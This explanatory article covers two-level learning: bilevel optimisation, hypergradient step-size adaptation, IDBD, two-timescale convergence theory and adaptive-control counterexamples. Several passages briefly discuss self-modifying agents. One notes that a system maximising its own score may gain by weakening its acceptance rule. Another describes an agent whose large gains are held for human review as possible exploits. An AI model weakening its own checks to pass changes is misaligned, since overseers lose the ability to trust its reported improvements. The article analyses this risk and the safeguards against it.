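# Two-level learning: separating parameter optimisation from modification of the learning algorithm

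## What the two levels are

Machine learning programs get better at a task by adjusting numbers called parameters. A designer chooses a model containing these parameters, a measure of error, and a learning rule, which computes new parameters from the data and the current ones. The computer then applies the rule thousands or millions of times. In most systems the rule stays as the designer wrote it. A two-level system adds a second process that changes the rule, its settings, or the model's architecture. The process that adjusts the parameters is the inner learner, and the second process is the outer controller, which papers also call the outer loop or the meta-level.

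Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 and Samuel's checkers program of 1959 both changed their behaviour in response to feedback, but their architectures and learning algorithms stayed fixed, as Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*. Later proposals made the learning procedure itself modifiable. In 1987 Schmidhuber described a way to evolve it, and in 1991 Bengio and colleagues gave a synapse's learning rule tunable parameters. Current systems range from programs that retune a single step size to language-model agents that edit the code they run on.

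### A polynomial classifier and what can change in it

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, use a very small learner as their example. It takes one number $x$ between −1 and 1 and predicts a label, +1 or −1, from the sign of a polynomial:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{sign}(p_w(x)), \qquad p_w(x) = w_0 + w_1 x + \dots + w_d x^d.$$

The weights $w_0, \dots, w_d$ are the parameters. To train them, gradient descent needs a smooth measure of error, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y\,p_w(x)})$, which is small when the polynomial $p_w(x)$ has the right sign and a large magnitude. Each step computes the slope of the average training loss $L_{tr}$ and moves the weights downhill, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_{tr}(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This loop is the inner learner, and it changes only $w$.

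An outer process that doubles $\eta$, or replaces gradient descent with a method that also uses the curvature of the loss, changes the learning rule. The learner then moves through the same set of polynomials by a different path. Raising the degree $d$ from 1 to 2 instead changes the architecture, the structure that determines which functions the parameters can express. For example, a dataset might have positive labels near both ends of the interval and negative labels between −½ and ½. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so no choice of $w_0$ and $w_1$ fits these labels, whichever optimiser is used. At degree 2, the polynomial $x^2 - \tfrac14$ fits them all.

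The learner also needs an acceptance rule, the test a proposed change must pass to be kept. In Wang and colleagues' version, the learner keeps a higher degree whenever a utility score, computed on finite evidence, goes up. The score is the rule's evaluation criterion. Requiring a gain of at least one point, instead of any gain, would change the acceptance rule but not the criterion. Scoring candidates on error plus computing time would change the criterion.

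(Wang and colleagues split a learner's state into five parts and file the degree under representation, apart from architecture. On their own account, though, an architecture matters to learnability through the functions it makes available, so one word can cover both.)

### The bilevel form

The usual way to write both levels down together is bilevel optimisation, which means minimising an outer objective whose value depends on the solution of an inner minimisation:

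$$\min_{\varphi \in \Phi} \; L_{val}(w^*(\varphi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\varphi) \in \arg\min_{w} L_{tr}(w, \varphi).$$

Here $\varphi$ collects the meta-parameters, the quantities the outer controller adjusts, and $\Phi$ is the set of values it may give them. For the polynomial classifier, $\varphi$ could hold the degree $d$ and the strength $\lambda$ of a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ in $L_{tr}$ that discourages large weights. $L_{tr}(w,\varphi)$ is the training loss under those settings, and $\arg\min$ denotes the set of weight vectors that minimise it. The inner learner returns one member of that set, $w^*(\varphi)$. $L_{val}$ is the loss on validation examples, which the inner learner never trains on. The outer controller fixes $\varphi$, lets the inner learner train to the end, scores the trained weights on the validation data, and compares the result with those for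 other values of $\varphi$.

Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, showed that this one form covers both hyperparameter tuning and meta-learning, two literatures that had little contact. Hyperparameter tuning involves a single task, and the goal is to find a good $w$, with $\varphi$ as a means to it. In meta-learning, both losses sum over many tasks, and the goal is to find a $\varphi$ that works well on new tasks.

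Using separate data for the outer level prevents it from merely choosing settings that overfit, as Dong (2026) notes in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Every polynomial of degree 2 is also a polynomial of degree 3 with $w_3 = 0$, so the lowest achievable training loss never rises with the degree. A controller that minimised training loss could therefore always choose the highest available degree and set $\lambda$ to zero, whatever the data.

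Franceschi and colleagues measured the effect of using the same data at both levels. Their outer variables were the weights of an image representation, and their inner variables were the weights of a simple classifier on top of it. The classifier had to distinguish five kinds of object after five gradient steps on one labelled image of each. When every practice task had separate training and validation images, the method reached 47.51% accuracy on new tasks. When the same images were used for the inner and outer losses, it reached 29.63%, where guessing gives 20%. In this experiment, that was worse than ordinary joint training of both parts on a single level, which reached 40.46%.

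The outer controller can overfit the validation data just as the inner learner can overfit the training data, so keeping the two sets separate does not always prevent overfitting. In another experiment, the same team let the outer controller tune a 256-by-256 feature matrix against 300 validation images. Training and validation accuracy both came close to 100%, but accuracy on a third, untouched set was better when the inner learner stopped well short of its optimum. Dong lists repeated use of the validation set among the method's continuing weaknesses.

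The exact formula also has an odd consequence for learning rules. If $L_{tr}$ has a single minimiser, any step size that lets gradient descent converge ends at the same $w^*(\varphi)$, and $\eta$ drops out of the problem. In that case the exact form can tune a degree or a penalty, but it cannot tune an optimiser. Franceschi and colleagues bring the optimiser back by replacing $w^*(\varphi)$ with $w_T(\varphi)$, the weights after a fixed number $T$ of inner steps. Now the step size matters, and so does the starting point. The replacement also yields a computable meta-gradient, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the meta-parameters, taken through the inner updates:

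$$\frac{d L_{val}}{d\varphi} = \left(\frac{\partial w_T}{\partial \varphi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L_{val}(w_T).$$

There is also a direct term when $\varphi$ appears in $L_{val}$ itself, as in the image experiment, where keeping only that term cut accuracy from 47.51% to 41.12%. The degree is a whole number, so we can't differentiate with respect to it, and a controller has to try different values and compare the results.

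As $T$ grows, solutions of the $T$-step problem approach those of the exact problem, provided (among other conditions) that the inner minimum is unique for every $\varphi$. The penalised polynomial classifier meets that condition at a fixed degree. Deep networks generally do not, and for them the computer works on the $T$-step problem rather than the exact one.

### Where the boundary falls

A running program does not mark which stored numbers are parameters and which are part of the learning rule. Gradient descent with momentum, for example, keeps a running average of past gradients, called the velocity, and uses it to update the weights. Franceschi and colleagues include the velocity in $w$ and count one inner learner. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, treat the velocity as a small memory that compresses gradients by its own gradient descent, so they count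 two nested problems in the same optimiser. They order levels by how often each component updates, and argue that architectures and optimisers are the same kind of thing at different levels. Both accounts describe the same arithmetic. The parameters can also include the learning rule itself, as in a recurrent network whose trained weights compute the updates, or in self-referential networks that rewrite their own rule.

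Tuning hyperparameters can change either the learning algorithm or the set of functions the model can express. Wang and colleagues class a change of learning rate, batch schedule or stopping rule as a change to the algorithm, because the set stays the same. Depth, width and the number of experts change the set. Wang and colleagues also put regularisation strength in this second group, which is debatable because the penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ leaves every polynomial of degree $d$ expressible and only adds more to the loss of those with larger weights. A learner that stops after $T$ small steps cannot get far from its starting weights, so even the step size limits which functions it reaches in practice. Testing whether a change alters the set is still a good way to classify it, if whoever applies the test specifies whether the set contains the functions the weights could encode or those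 training can reach.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a precise reason to suspect that the distinction is empty. If a system works from a fixed stock of resources, one fixed procedure can simulate the whole system, including edits to its improvement rule. However the system is described, an experimenter can still test for a difference between the two levels. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, proposes testing transfer to new tasks. A change to parameters alters what a system has learned but leaves how it learns roughly the same, whereas a change to the learning rule alters the learning profile across several tasks. For the polynomial classifier, the test is to reset the weights and supply a new dataset. If only the weights had changed, the classifier learns the new data as it would have at the start, but if the controller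 had doubled $\eta$, the learning curve looks different.

Koch also asks analysts to state where they draw the boundary of the system. A network updated by an outside trainer does not modify itself, but for Koch the same update can count as self-modification if the system includes the trainer. For two-level systems, it is more convenient to use "self-modification" only for changes a system makes to its own learning rule, architecture or acceptance rule, and not for weight updates.

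### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Koch's framework separates three roles. A functional rule constrains how the system behaves, as a set of weights does. A modification mechanism changes a rule, as an optimiser does. An evaluation criterion, such as a loss function, serves to select or judge changes. One component may fill several roles, but a change to a rule need not touch the mechanism that made it or the criterion that kept it. Koch then sorts changes into four regimes by the deepest thing that changes. Applied to the polynomial classifier, with the boundary drawn around learner and controller together, the sorting looks like this:

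| Event | What changes | Expressible functions | Koch's regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling new points with frozen weights | nothing | same | fixed |
| One gradient step | parameters | same | local |
| New step size or optimiser | learning rule | same | structural |
| Degree raised by one | architecture | more | structural |
| Computing time added to the score | evaluation criterion | same | evaluative |

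Koch finds no uncontroversial artificial example of the evaluative regime today. When engineers change a reward function, the change comes from outside the model, or from inside a larger system under another criterion that the engineers keep fixed.

Koch treats the depth of a change as independent of whether the system knows it is making the change. A change is reflexive if an internal representation of its target helps to bring it about, and blind if no such representation plays a part. The controller of the polynomial classifier, for example, can make a blind structural change by raising the degree through trial and error, with no representation of what a degree is. In the same way, a system may rewrite its learning rule without having a model of that rule. A system may also describe itself well without controlling anything it describes. A person could not gain the power to alter a single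 synapse just by studying a complete map of their own neural wiring. Koch reports no experiments, but the claim is conceptual, and cases like these are enough to support it.

### Why keep the levels apart

An outer controller evaluates a change by its results, which take time to appear. If the degree rises from 1 to 2 and the new weight $w_2$ starts at zero, the classifier initially behaves exactly as before, so its initial validation loss doesn't show what degree 2 can do. Timescale separation addresses this by having the outer controller make changes slowly enough that the inner learner nearly settles between them. This takes a lot of computation because every outer step requires many inner steps. The parameters can also be the slower part. In agents built on language models, Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower and more stable, and changes to the surrounding prompts, tools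 and control code as faster and easier to reverse.

The two levels also need different evidence, for the reasons the image experiment shows. Judging changes also requires a fixed standard. Koch requires only that some criterion stay fixed during any determinate choice between keeping and discarding a change, though the criterion may change later. Wang and colleagues need a stricter condition, because a system that maximises its own score may gain by weakening the acceptance rule. Their statistical guarantee holds only if that rule stays fixed, or if every permitted edit to it preserves the same limits.

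*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent built on this pattern. The agent's improvement procedure consists of editable files, but a fixed kernel grades every proposed edit on two sets of tasks, one of them held out. The kernel rejects an edit if either score falls by more than 0.03. It sets aside any edit with a gain above 0.3 for human review, presumably because a gain that large is more likely to be an error or an exploit than progress.

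The objection to this is that whatever stays fixed also limits what the system can improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, argue that a fixed meta agent (their term for a system that modifies another) can improve the base system only within the bounds of its own design, and that adding another controller on top only moves the problem up a level. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes the same objection, that the improvement procedure is almost always a fixed program that nothing improves. For example, a controller that can only raise the polynomial learner's degree by one will never add a sine wave as a feature, however badly polynomials fit.

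The objection is weaker than it sounds if it concerns which improvements are reachable at all. A fixed procedure can edit an improvement rule, so a fixed controller that may write arbitrary code is limited far less than a fixed controller with only one move. The objection is more plausible if it concerns speed, which Zhang and colleagues stress in their abstract, but then it needs evidence. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets a reasonable standard: successive revisions of the method must make later adaptation better once later attempts inherit them, so a single improved agent is not enough.

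Zhang and colleagues' own system keeps its evaluation and underlying language model fixed, and in the main experiments it also fixes how it picks which agents to build on. A system can propose changes freely even when the test for accepting them is fixed. But it cannot then repair a flawed test, such as one whose held-out data never resembled the conditions of use.

Koch lists questions to ask of any architecture, among them what the target of a change is and which criterion stays stable during selection. With evidence and speed added, four questions cover the systems at issue here, from step-size adaptation to coding agents:

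- What may the outer controller change?
- On what evidence?
- How fast, compared with the inner learner?
- What stays fixed?

Wang and colleagues answer three of these questions for their classifier. The optimiser and the degree may change in response to finite evidence, such as a validation summary, while the utility score and the rule of keeping any change that raises it stay fixed. They don't specify the speed, which matters even for a much simpler controller whose only meta-parameter is the step size $\eta$.

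## Adapting the step size, and why the outer controller must be slow

The smallest two-level learner has one weight $w$, one step size $\alpha$, and a rule for changing each. The inner learner runs gradient descent on a loss $f$:

$$w' = w - \alpha f'(w),$$

where $f'(w)$ is the slope of the loss at $w$ and $w'$ is the next weight. The loss after this step is $f(w - \alpha f'(w))$, which depends on $\alpha$. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is $-f'(w)\,f'(w')$. If the outer controller also uses gradient descent, with its own step size $\beta$, it moves $\alpha$ against that derivative:

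$$\alpha' = \alpha + \beta f'(w)\,f'(w').$$

If the slopes before and after the step have the same sign, the step stopped short of the minimum and $\alpha$ grows; if they have opposite signs, the step overshot and $\alpha$ shrinks. Almeida and colleagues proposed the method in 1999 as a heuristic, and Baydin and colleagues later rediscovered it and named it hypergradient descent. The controller may change only $\alpha$, using the two slopes, and $\beta$ sets how fast it does so. The loss, $\beta$ and both formulas stay fixed.

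### A worked divergence

Take $f(w) = w^2/2$, whose slope at $w$ is just $w$. The inner step becomes $w' = (1-\alpha)w$, so any fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 shrinks the weight at every step, and $\alpha = 1$ reaches the minimum at once. Starting from $w = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, two values of $\beta$ give very different runs:

| Step | $w$ ($\beta = 0.001$) | $\alpha$ | $w$ ($\beta = 0.05$) | $\alpha$ |
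|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.19 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 0.256 | −32.4 | −9.98 |
| 3 | 5.43 | 0.295 | −356 | 566 |

With $\beta = 0.001$ the weight keeps shrinking and $\alpha$ settles near 0.334. With $\beta = 0.05$ the next weight is about 201,000.

Substituting the inner step into the outer one gives the reason:

$$1 - \alpha' = (1 - \beta w^2)(1 - \alpha).$$

So each outer step multiplies the distance between $\alpha$ and its best value, 1, by $1 - \beta w^2$. The controller's effective step size is $\beta w^2$, and at a fixed $w$ the controller converges only if $\beta w^2$ is below 2. At $w = 10$, $\beta w^2$ is 0.1 in the slow run and 5 in the fast run, so in the fast run $\alpha$ jumps past 1 to a point four times as far away on the other side. At $\alpha = 4.6$ the inner learner overshoots too, and the weight moves to −32.4, which raises the controller's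 effective step size above 50.

Each process is stable when the other is held fixed at a suitable value. If $\alpha$ is fixed anywhere between 0 and 2, the weight goes to zero. If $w$ is fixed at any non-zero value between −6.3 and 6.3, $\alpha$ goes to 1, even with $\beta = 0.05$. The instability comes from the coupling, because a large weight speeds up the controller and a badly chosen $\alpha$ enlarges the weight.

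Clamping $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.9 would stop the blow-up, because the weight could then never grow. Refusing any step that raises the loss would not be enough by itself. From $w = 9$ and $\alpha = 4.6$, the weight would stay at 9, where $\beta w^2$ is about 4, and $\alpha$ would swing between ever larger positive and negative values.

A step-size controller can also be too slow. In the slow run, $\alpha$ stops at 0.334, far from 1, because the evidence shrinks with $w^2$ and runs out as the weight reaches the minimum. At $\beta = 0.00001$, $\alpha$ would stop at about 0.105, and the controller would have learned almost nothing.

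### One step size per weight

Sutton's Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta algorithm (IDBD) of 1992 gives every weight its own step size. It predicts a target $y^*$ as a weighted sum of inputs $x_i$, with error $\delta = y^* - \sum_i w_i x_i$, and stores the logarithm $b_i$ of each step size. One round of updates is

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \theta\,\delta x_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{b_i}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta x_i,$$

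$$h_i \leftarrow h_i\,[1 - \alpha_i x_i^2]^+ + \alpha_i\,\delta x_i.$$

The constant $\theta$ has the same role as $\beta$, and $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The exponential keeps every step size positive, so a value like −9.98 cannot occur, but the step sizes have no upper bound. The trace $h_i$ accumulates recent updates to $w_i$. If those updates all moved the weight in the same direction, the step size grows when the current update has that direction too and shrinks when it has the opposite one. The trace approximates the derivative of $w_i$ with respect to $b_i$, so a single outer update can use information from many past inner steps. Learned update rules extend this use of long meta-gradients much further.

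*MetaOptimize* (2024) criticises IDBD and its extensions for ignoring how changes in the step sizes should affect the rule that updates them. IDBD computes its trace as if $b_i$ had been constant, which is a fair approximation only if $\theta$ is small. Its derivation therefore assumes that the outer level changes slowly.

*Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) compares IDBD with RMSProp and Adam, standard optimisers that also give every weight its own step size. RMSProp and Adam divide by a running estimate of the gradient's magnitude, regardless of whether the resulting step size lowers the loss. One test had 20 inputs. Fifteen of the correct weights were always zero, and the other five were +1 or −1, with one of them flipping sign every 20 samples. Doing well on this test requires tiny step sizes for the fifteen constant weights and large ones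 for the other five. IDBD found such step sizes and matched a version of gradient descent that had been given the right answer for the constant weights, while Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than gradient descent with a single step size.

In another test, the learner tracked one drifting number through noise. Faster drift calls for a larger step size. With noise of standard deviation 1, the best value is about 0.62 when the target's change per step has standard deviation 1, and 0.91 when it has standard deviation 3. But faster drift also produces larger errors, so RMSProp lowered its step size when it should have raised it. IDBD stayed close to the best step size.

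These are small linear problems, and Degris and colleagues acknowledge the obstacle to using IDBD elsewhere. When they made the flipping weights ten times smaller or ten times larger, the best $\theta$ shifted by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain gradient descent did not change. The worked example suggests a similar shift, because its safe range for $\beta$ scales as $1/w^2$, so a hundredfold range of weights already accounts for four orders of magnitude. *Learning to Forget* (2026) still builds on IDBD, adapting weight decay (a steady pull of each weight towards zero) alongside the step size.

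### What the proofs now cover

Dividing the hypergradient by the squared slope removes the dependence on scale. For $f(w) = w^2/2$, the outer update becomes $\alpha' = \alpha + \eta(1 - \alpha)$, where $\eta$ is the new outer step size. This update doesn't depend on the weight, and $\alpha$ converges to 1 from any starting value if $\eta$ is between 0 and 2. With several weights of different curvature, the update depends on the weights again, because the best step size varies with the direction of the gradient.

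Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, analysed this normalised rule for smooth convex losses, using theory from online learning. At each step the controller picks a step size (or a matrix of them) and receives a score:

$$h_w(\alpha) = \frac{f(w - \alpha \nabla f(w)) - f(w)}{\lVert \nabla f(w) \rVert^2}.$$

Lower is better. Gradient descent on a sequence of convex scores has a known guarantee: after $K$ rounds its total exceeds that of the best single choice in hindsight by at most a quantity $\rho_K$, the regret, which grows only like $\sqrt K$. Chu and colleagues turned this into a bound on the loss,

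$$f(w_{K+1}) - f^* \;\le\; \frac{\Delta^2}{K\,(\gamma_K - \rho_K / K)},$$

which holds once the bracket is positive. Here $f^*$ is the minimum, $\Delta$ measures how far from a minimiser the run can start, and $\gamma_K$ is the average progress that the best fixed step size would have made at the points the run visited. If $L$ is the largest curvature, $\gamma_K$ is at least $1/(2L)$, the guarantee for ordinary gradient descent, and it can be much larger. Gao, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Methods with Online Scaling*, had introduced the framework, with the comparison to the best step size for the actual trajectory in place of a worst case.

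The bracket also explains an old complaint about the method. For a single weight with step sizes limited to the range from 0 to $2/L$, the regret bound gives $\rho_K/K = 6/(L\sqrt K)$, so in the worst case it guarantees nothing for the first 144 steps. On a toy quadratic, Chu and colleagues watched the loss climb to $10^{30}$ before it fell quickly. They interpret the climb as the controller's warm-up, but note that any sensible user would have stopped the run long before it ended. Their remedy is a null step: when a proposed step would raise the loss, the method leaves the weights unchanged but still updates the step size. This prevents the climb but doesn't shorten the warm-up, and it requires an extra evaluation of the loss each time. Replacing the outer gradient descent with AdaGrad, which tunes its own steps from past gradients, shortens the warm-up. Near the minimum of a strongly convex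 loss, the method speeds up as it goes, and the best variant kept pace with L-BFGS, a strong classical method, on deterministic convex problems.

These results all require the score to be convex in the step size, and *Operator Splitting Methods with Online Scaling* (2026) states this requirement explicitly for its own extension of the method. A convex loss meets the requirement, but the loss of a deep network is generally not convex along a gradient direction, so we can conclude little about deep learning from these theorems.

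Noise is the other gap. Large-scale training computes each gradient on a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. *Stochastic Gradient Methods with Online Scaling* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang from the one behind *Hyperagents*) constructs a case in which the method fails because it scores each step on the same batch that produced it. There are two examples and one weight. The loss of example A is zero for negative weights and $w^2/2$ between 0 and 1, and the loss of example B is its mirror image. Both are smallest at $w = 0$. The weight starts at $w = 1$ with $\alpha = 2$. If the sample is A, the step lands on $w = -1$, where A's loss and slope are both zero, so the method leaves $\alpha$ at 2. If the sample is B, the slope at $w = 1$ is zero and the weight doesn't move. The weight therefore bounces between 1 and −1 forever, and the average loss over both examples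 never falls.

Scoring each step on an independent batch fixes this. When a step computed on batch A is scored on batch B, the score reflects the overshoot and $\alpha$ decreases. The image experiment of Franceschi and colleagues failed for a similar reason, as it used the same data at both levels. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence with independent batches if the batches are large enough. Their experiments nevertheless use the unsafe same-batch version, because independent scoring gave cautious step sizes and slow progress. The same-batch version did well on the two image classifiers they trained, against baselines that all ran at a single step size of 0.001. Since they set the new method's outer rate separately for each task, the comparison probably favours the new method somewhat.

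Their other provable method enforces separation between the levels. It builds on SVRG, which computes a gradient over the full dataset from time to time and uses it to correct the noisy gradients in between. The controller changes the step size only when a full gradient is computed, so the information it uses contains no sampling noise. The proof needs many inner steps between these changes, though. Let $\kappa$ be the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For a single adapted step size, one choice covered by the theorem takes $9\kappa^3$ inner steps per outer step and divides the learned step size by $3\kappa^2$. At $\kappa = 10$, a mild value, that means 9,000 inner steps for each change and a step 300 times smaller than the one learned. The version they ran updates the step size at every inner step. Their conclusion lists two open questions, one of which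 is whether this version can be proved to converge.

### The two-timescale theorem

Borkar proved the general result on coupled processes of different speeds in 1997, and Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates it before extending it. Write $w_n$ for the inner learner's parameters and $\varphi_n$ for the outer controller's setting after $n$ steps:

$$w_{n+1} = w_n + a_n\,[\,h(w_n, \varphi_n) + M_{n+1}\,],$$
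$$\varphi_{n+1} = \varphi_n + b_n\,[\,g(w_n, \varphi_n) + M'_{n+1}\,].$$

The functions $h$ and $g$ give the average direction of movement. For an inner learner that descends its training loss, $h$ is minus the gradient. $M$ and $M'$ are noise terms whose average is zero given everything that has happened so far. The theorem assumes the following:

- $h$ and $g$ are Lipschitz, which means that a small change in their inputs changes their outputs at most proportionally, and the noise variance grows no faster than the squared size of $w$ and $\varphi$.
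- The step sizes $a_n$ and $b_n$ each add up to infinity, so neither process stalls, while their squares have finite sums, so the noise averages out.
- The ratio $b_n / a_n$ goes to zero.
- Both sequences stay bounded.
- With $\varphi$ held fixed, the noiseless inner process $dw/dt = h(w, \varphi)$ has one stable resting point $w^*(\varphi)$, and this point is a Lipschitz function of $\varphi$.
- The outer process with the inner learner at rest, $d\varphi/dt = g(w^*(\varphi), \varphi)$, has one resting point $\varphi^*$ that attracts it from everywhere.

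Then with probability 1 the setting converges to $\varphi^*$ and the parameters converge to $w^*(\varphi^*)$.

We can measure time by adding up step sizes. Over a stretch of steps in which the inner step sizes sum to a fixed $T$, the outer step sizes sum to at most $T$ times the largest ratio $b_n/a_n$ in that stretch, which goes to zero for later stretches. The setting hardly moves, so the inner learner behaves as if the setting were constant. Over a stretch in which the *outer* step sizes sum to $T$, the inner sum goes to infinity for later stretches, which gives the parameters time to get arbitrarily close to $w^*(\varphi)$. The controller therefore moves as if the inner learner had already settled at every setting, and the two-level problem reduces to a one-level problem in $\varphi$.

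*Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) gets its best rate of convergence with the inner learner's step size $a_n$ proportional to $n^{-2/3}$ and the controller's step size $b_n$ proportional to $n^{-1}$. If the two step sizes start equal, the controller is ten times slower than the inner learner after a thousand steps and a hundred times slower after a million.

The theorem fits step-size adaptation less well than it fits the adaptation of a setting such as a penalty strength, which moves the inner minimum itself. In the worked example, the inner resting point is $w = 0$ for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. At that point both slopes vanish and $g$ is zero whatever $\alpha$ is, so no single $\varphi^*$ exists. This is the exact bilevel problem again, from which the step size drops out. A step-size controller gets its evidence from an inner learner that has not settled. In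 the drifting tasks of Degris and colleagues, the weights never come to rest and the long-run error depends on $\alpha$, so the controller keeps receiving evidence.

### Where real learners break the assumptions

*Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) calls the single resting point the most important assumption, since it is what links the fast process to the slow one. Neural networks have many minima. A one-weight example is enough to see what goes wrong. Let the inner loss be

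$$L_{tr}(w, \varphi) = \tfrac14 (w^2 - 1)^2 - \varphi w.$$

At $\varphi = 0$ the loss has minima at −1 and 1. If the weight starts at −1 and the controller raises $\varphi$ very slowly, the left minimum drifts to the right until it disappears at $\varphi \approx 0.385$, when the weight is near −0.58. Gradient descent then moves the weight to about 1.15. Slowing the controller further doesn't make this jump smaller. If the controller then lowers $\varphi$, the weight stays on the right until $\varphi$ falls below about −0.385. Between these two thresholds, the resting point therefore depends on past values of $\varphi$ as well as the current one.

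Part of the theorem still holds. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* gives a version for a local resting point. It applies to runs whose inner parameters eventually stay inside a region from which that point attracts them at every setting. In the example above, this works as long as $\varphi$ stays well inside the range from −0.385 to 0.385. Borkar's 2024 extension drops the uniqueness requirement. The inner learner then has a set of possible long-run behaviours at each setting, and the controller's direction can be the average of $g$ over any member of that set. This limits where the setting can end up but no longer determines a single point. Borkar says that finding a rule for which behaviour the noise selects "remains a challenge".

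Step sizes that never vanish are just as common. A learner needs them when the problem drifts, because it stops tracking the changes if its steps shrink to zero. Many training runs do shrink the inner step size, but if the schedule shrinks the outer one by the same factor, their ratio doesn't change. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to the correlated data that an agent collects as it acts, but still requires the ratio to go to zero. With constant step sizes and persistent noise, the parameters will usually, at best, hover near the right values.

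Abrupt changes violate the Lipschitz condition on $w^*(\varphi)$. A new dataset can move the minimum a long way in one step, and a controller that adds units to a network changes the weight space itself, which two-timescale schemes for changing network structure have to handle.

The assumption that both sequences stay bounded excludes exactly what happened in the run with $\beta = 0.05$. Borkar notes that boundedness usually has to be proved separately. *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) instead derives it from conditions on the noise, the step sizes and the stability of the two noiseless processes. This makes the theorem more useful as a safety argument, which would otherwise assume part of what it is meant to establish.

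### The Rohrs counterexamples

Engineers in adaptive control met a related problem in the 1980s. An adaptive controller uses feedback to steer a physical process and adjusts its own feedback gain as it runs, so it also has a fast level and a slow one. By about 1980, researchers had proved that such systems were stable under certain assumptions. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein then showed that the stability guarantees could fail for processes only slightly different from those the proofs covered.

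In their best-known example, the designer models the process as $dy/dt = -y + 2u$, with input $u$ and output $y$. Feedback $u = -ky$ gives $dy/dt = -(1 + 2k)y$, which is stable for every positive gain $k$. The real process also has a component that reacts about fifteen times faster and barely affects slow behaviour, so it is easy to leave out of the model. With this component included, the loop becomes unstable once $k$ exceeds about 17, and at that gain it oscillates at roughly 16 radians per second.

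The adaptive rule changes the gain in proportion to the product of the tracking error and the output. The hypergradient has the same form, since it is a product of two slopes. A small persistent oscillation at about 16 radians per second makes the product of error and output positive on average, so the gain rises slowly. The output looks fine for a long time, until the gain crosses the limit beyond which the system diverges. Slower adaptation would mostly delay this, because the gain would still drift upwards.

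The mathematics was correct, but the proofs covered a model without the fast component, and the adaptive rule pushed the system into the region where that component mattered. The same thing can happen to the one-weight learner. Suppose each gradient arrives one step late, as it can when several machines train in parallel, so that $w_{n+1} = w_n - \alpha w_{n-1}$. The learner is then stable only for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, instead of between 0 and 2. A clamp at 1.9, safe by the earlier argument, now allows values at which the weight grows without limit.

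A recent result on neural networks gives a milder version of this lesson. Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied an infinitely wide network whose second layer trains $1/\varepsilon$ times faster than its first. Both layers hold ordinary parameters, so this is timescale separation inside a single inner learner. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had conjectured that the network learns the target function in stages. Gerbelot and Mourrat proved the first two stages, in which the network learns the constant part in a time of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the linear part in a time of order $\sqrt\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the linear part takes roughly a hundred times as long, up to constants. For later stages, the conjecture had dropped the terms for parts already learned,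 treating those parts as finished. The proof shows that these terms cannot be dropped. While a small fraction of the neurons grows to fit the quadratic part, the others have to rearrange to preserve what the network has already learned, and this affects the whole stage. So a component that has settled can still influence later learning, even where the separation of speeds holds.

### Three coupled levels

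Much less is known about systems in which a third process adjusts the controller. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (Bychkov, 2026) studies a drone swarm that learns at three speeds. Every 10 to 100 milliseconds, each drone adjusts its control weights by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Every 1 to 10 seconds, reinforcement learning updates the policy that coordinates the group. Every 10 to 100 seconds, a meta-learner changes settings for both, including the constants of the Hebbian rule. The levels form a loop because the drones' weights determine the coordinator's input, and the coordinator sends back a signal that scales the drones' learning.

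Bychkov gives several reasons why the two-timescale theorem doesn't cover this system. The strongest is that all three levels run at fixed rates, so no ratio between them goes to zero. Applying the theorem to neighbouring pairs would also miss effects that travel around the whole loop. Bychkov also argues that existing results assume both processes optimise the same kind of objective. This seems mistaken, at least for Borkar's version, where $h$ and $g$ can be any Lipschitz functions and need not be gradients. If all three rates did shrink, both ratios went to zero, and each level had a unique resting point, the settling argument would presumably work twice.

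For fixed rates, Bychkov proves that the total error stays below a bound that does not grow with time, which is a weaker result than convergence. The conditions include limits on each level's learning rate, Lipschitz maps from one level to the next, and a decay term that stops the Hebbian weights from growing indefinitely. If one Hebbian update moves a drone's weights by at most $\Delta$, and the map from weights to the coordinator's inputs magnifies changes by a factor of at most $L_\phi$, then $N$ updates between two coordinator updates shift those inputs by at most $L_\phi N \Delta$. The stated periods allow $N$ to be anywhere between 10 and 1,000, so the permitted $\Delta$ depends heavily on the periods a designer chooses. The coordinator and the meta-learner are both allowed a period of 10 seconds, in which case their timescales are not separated.

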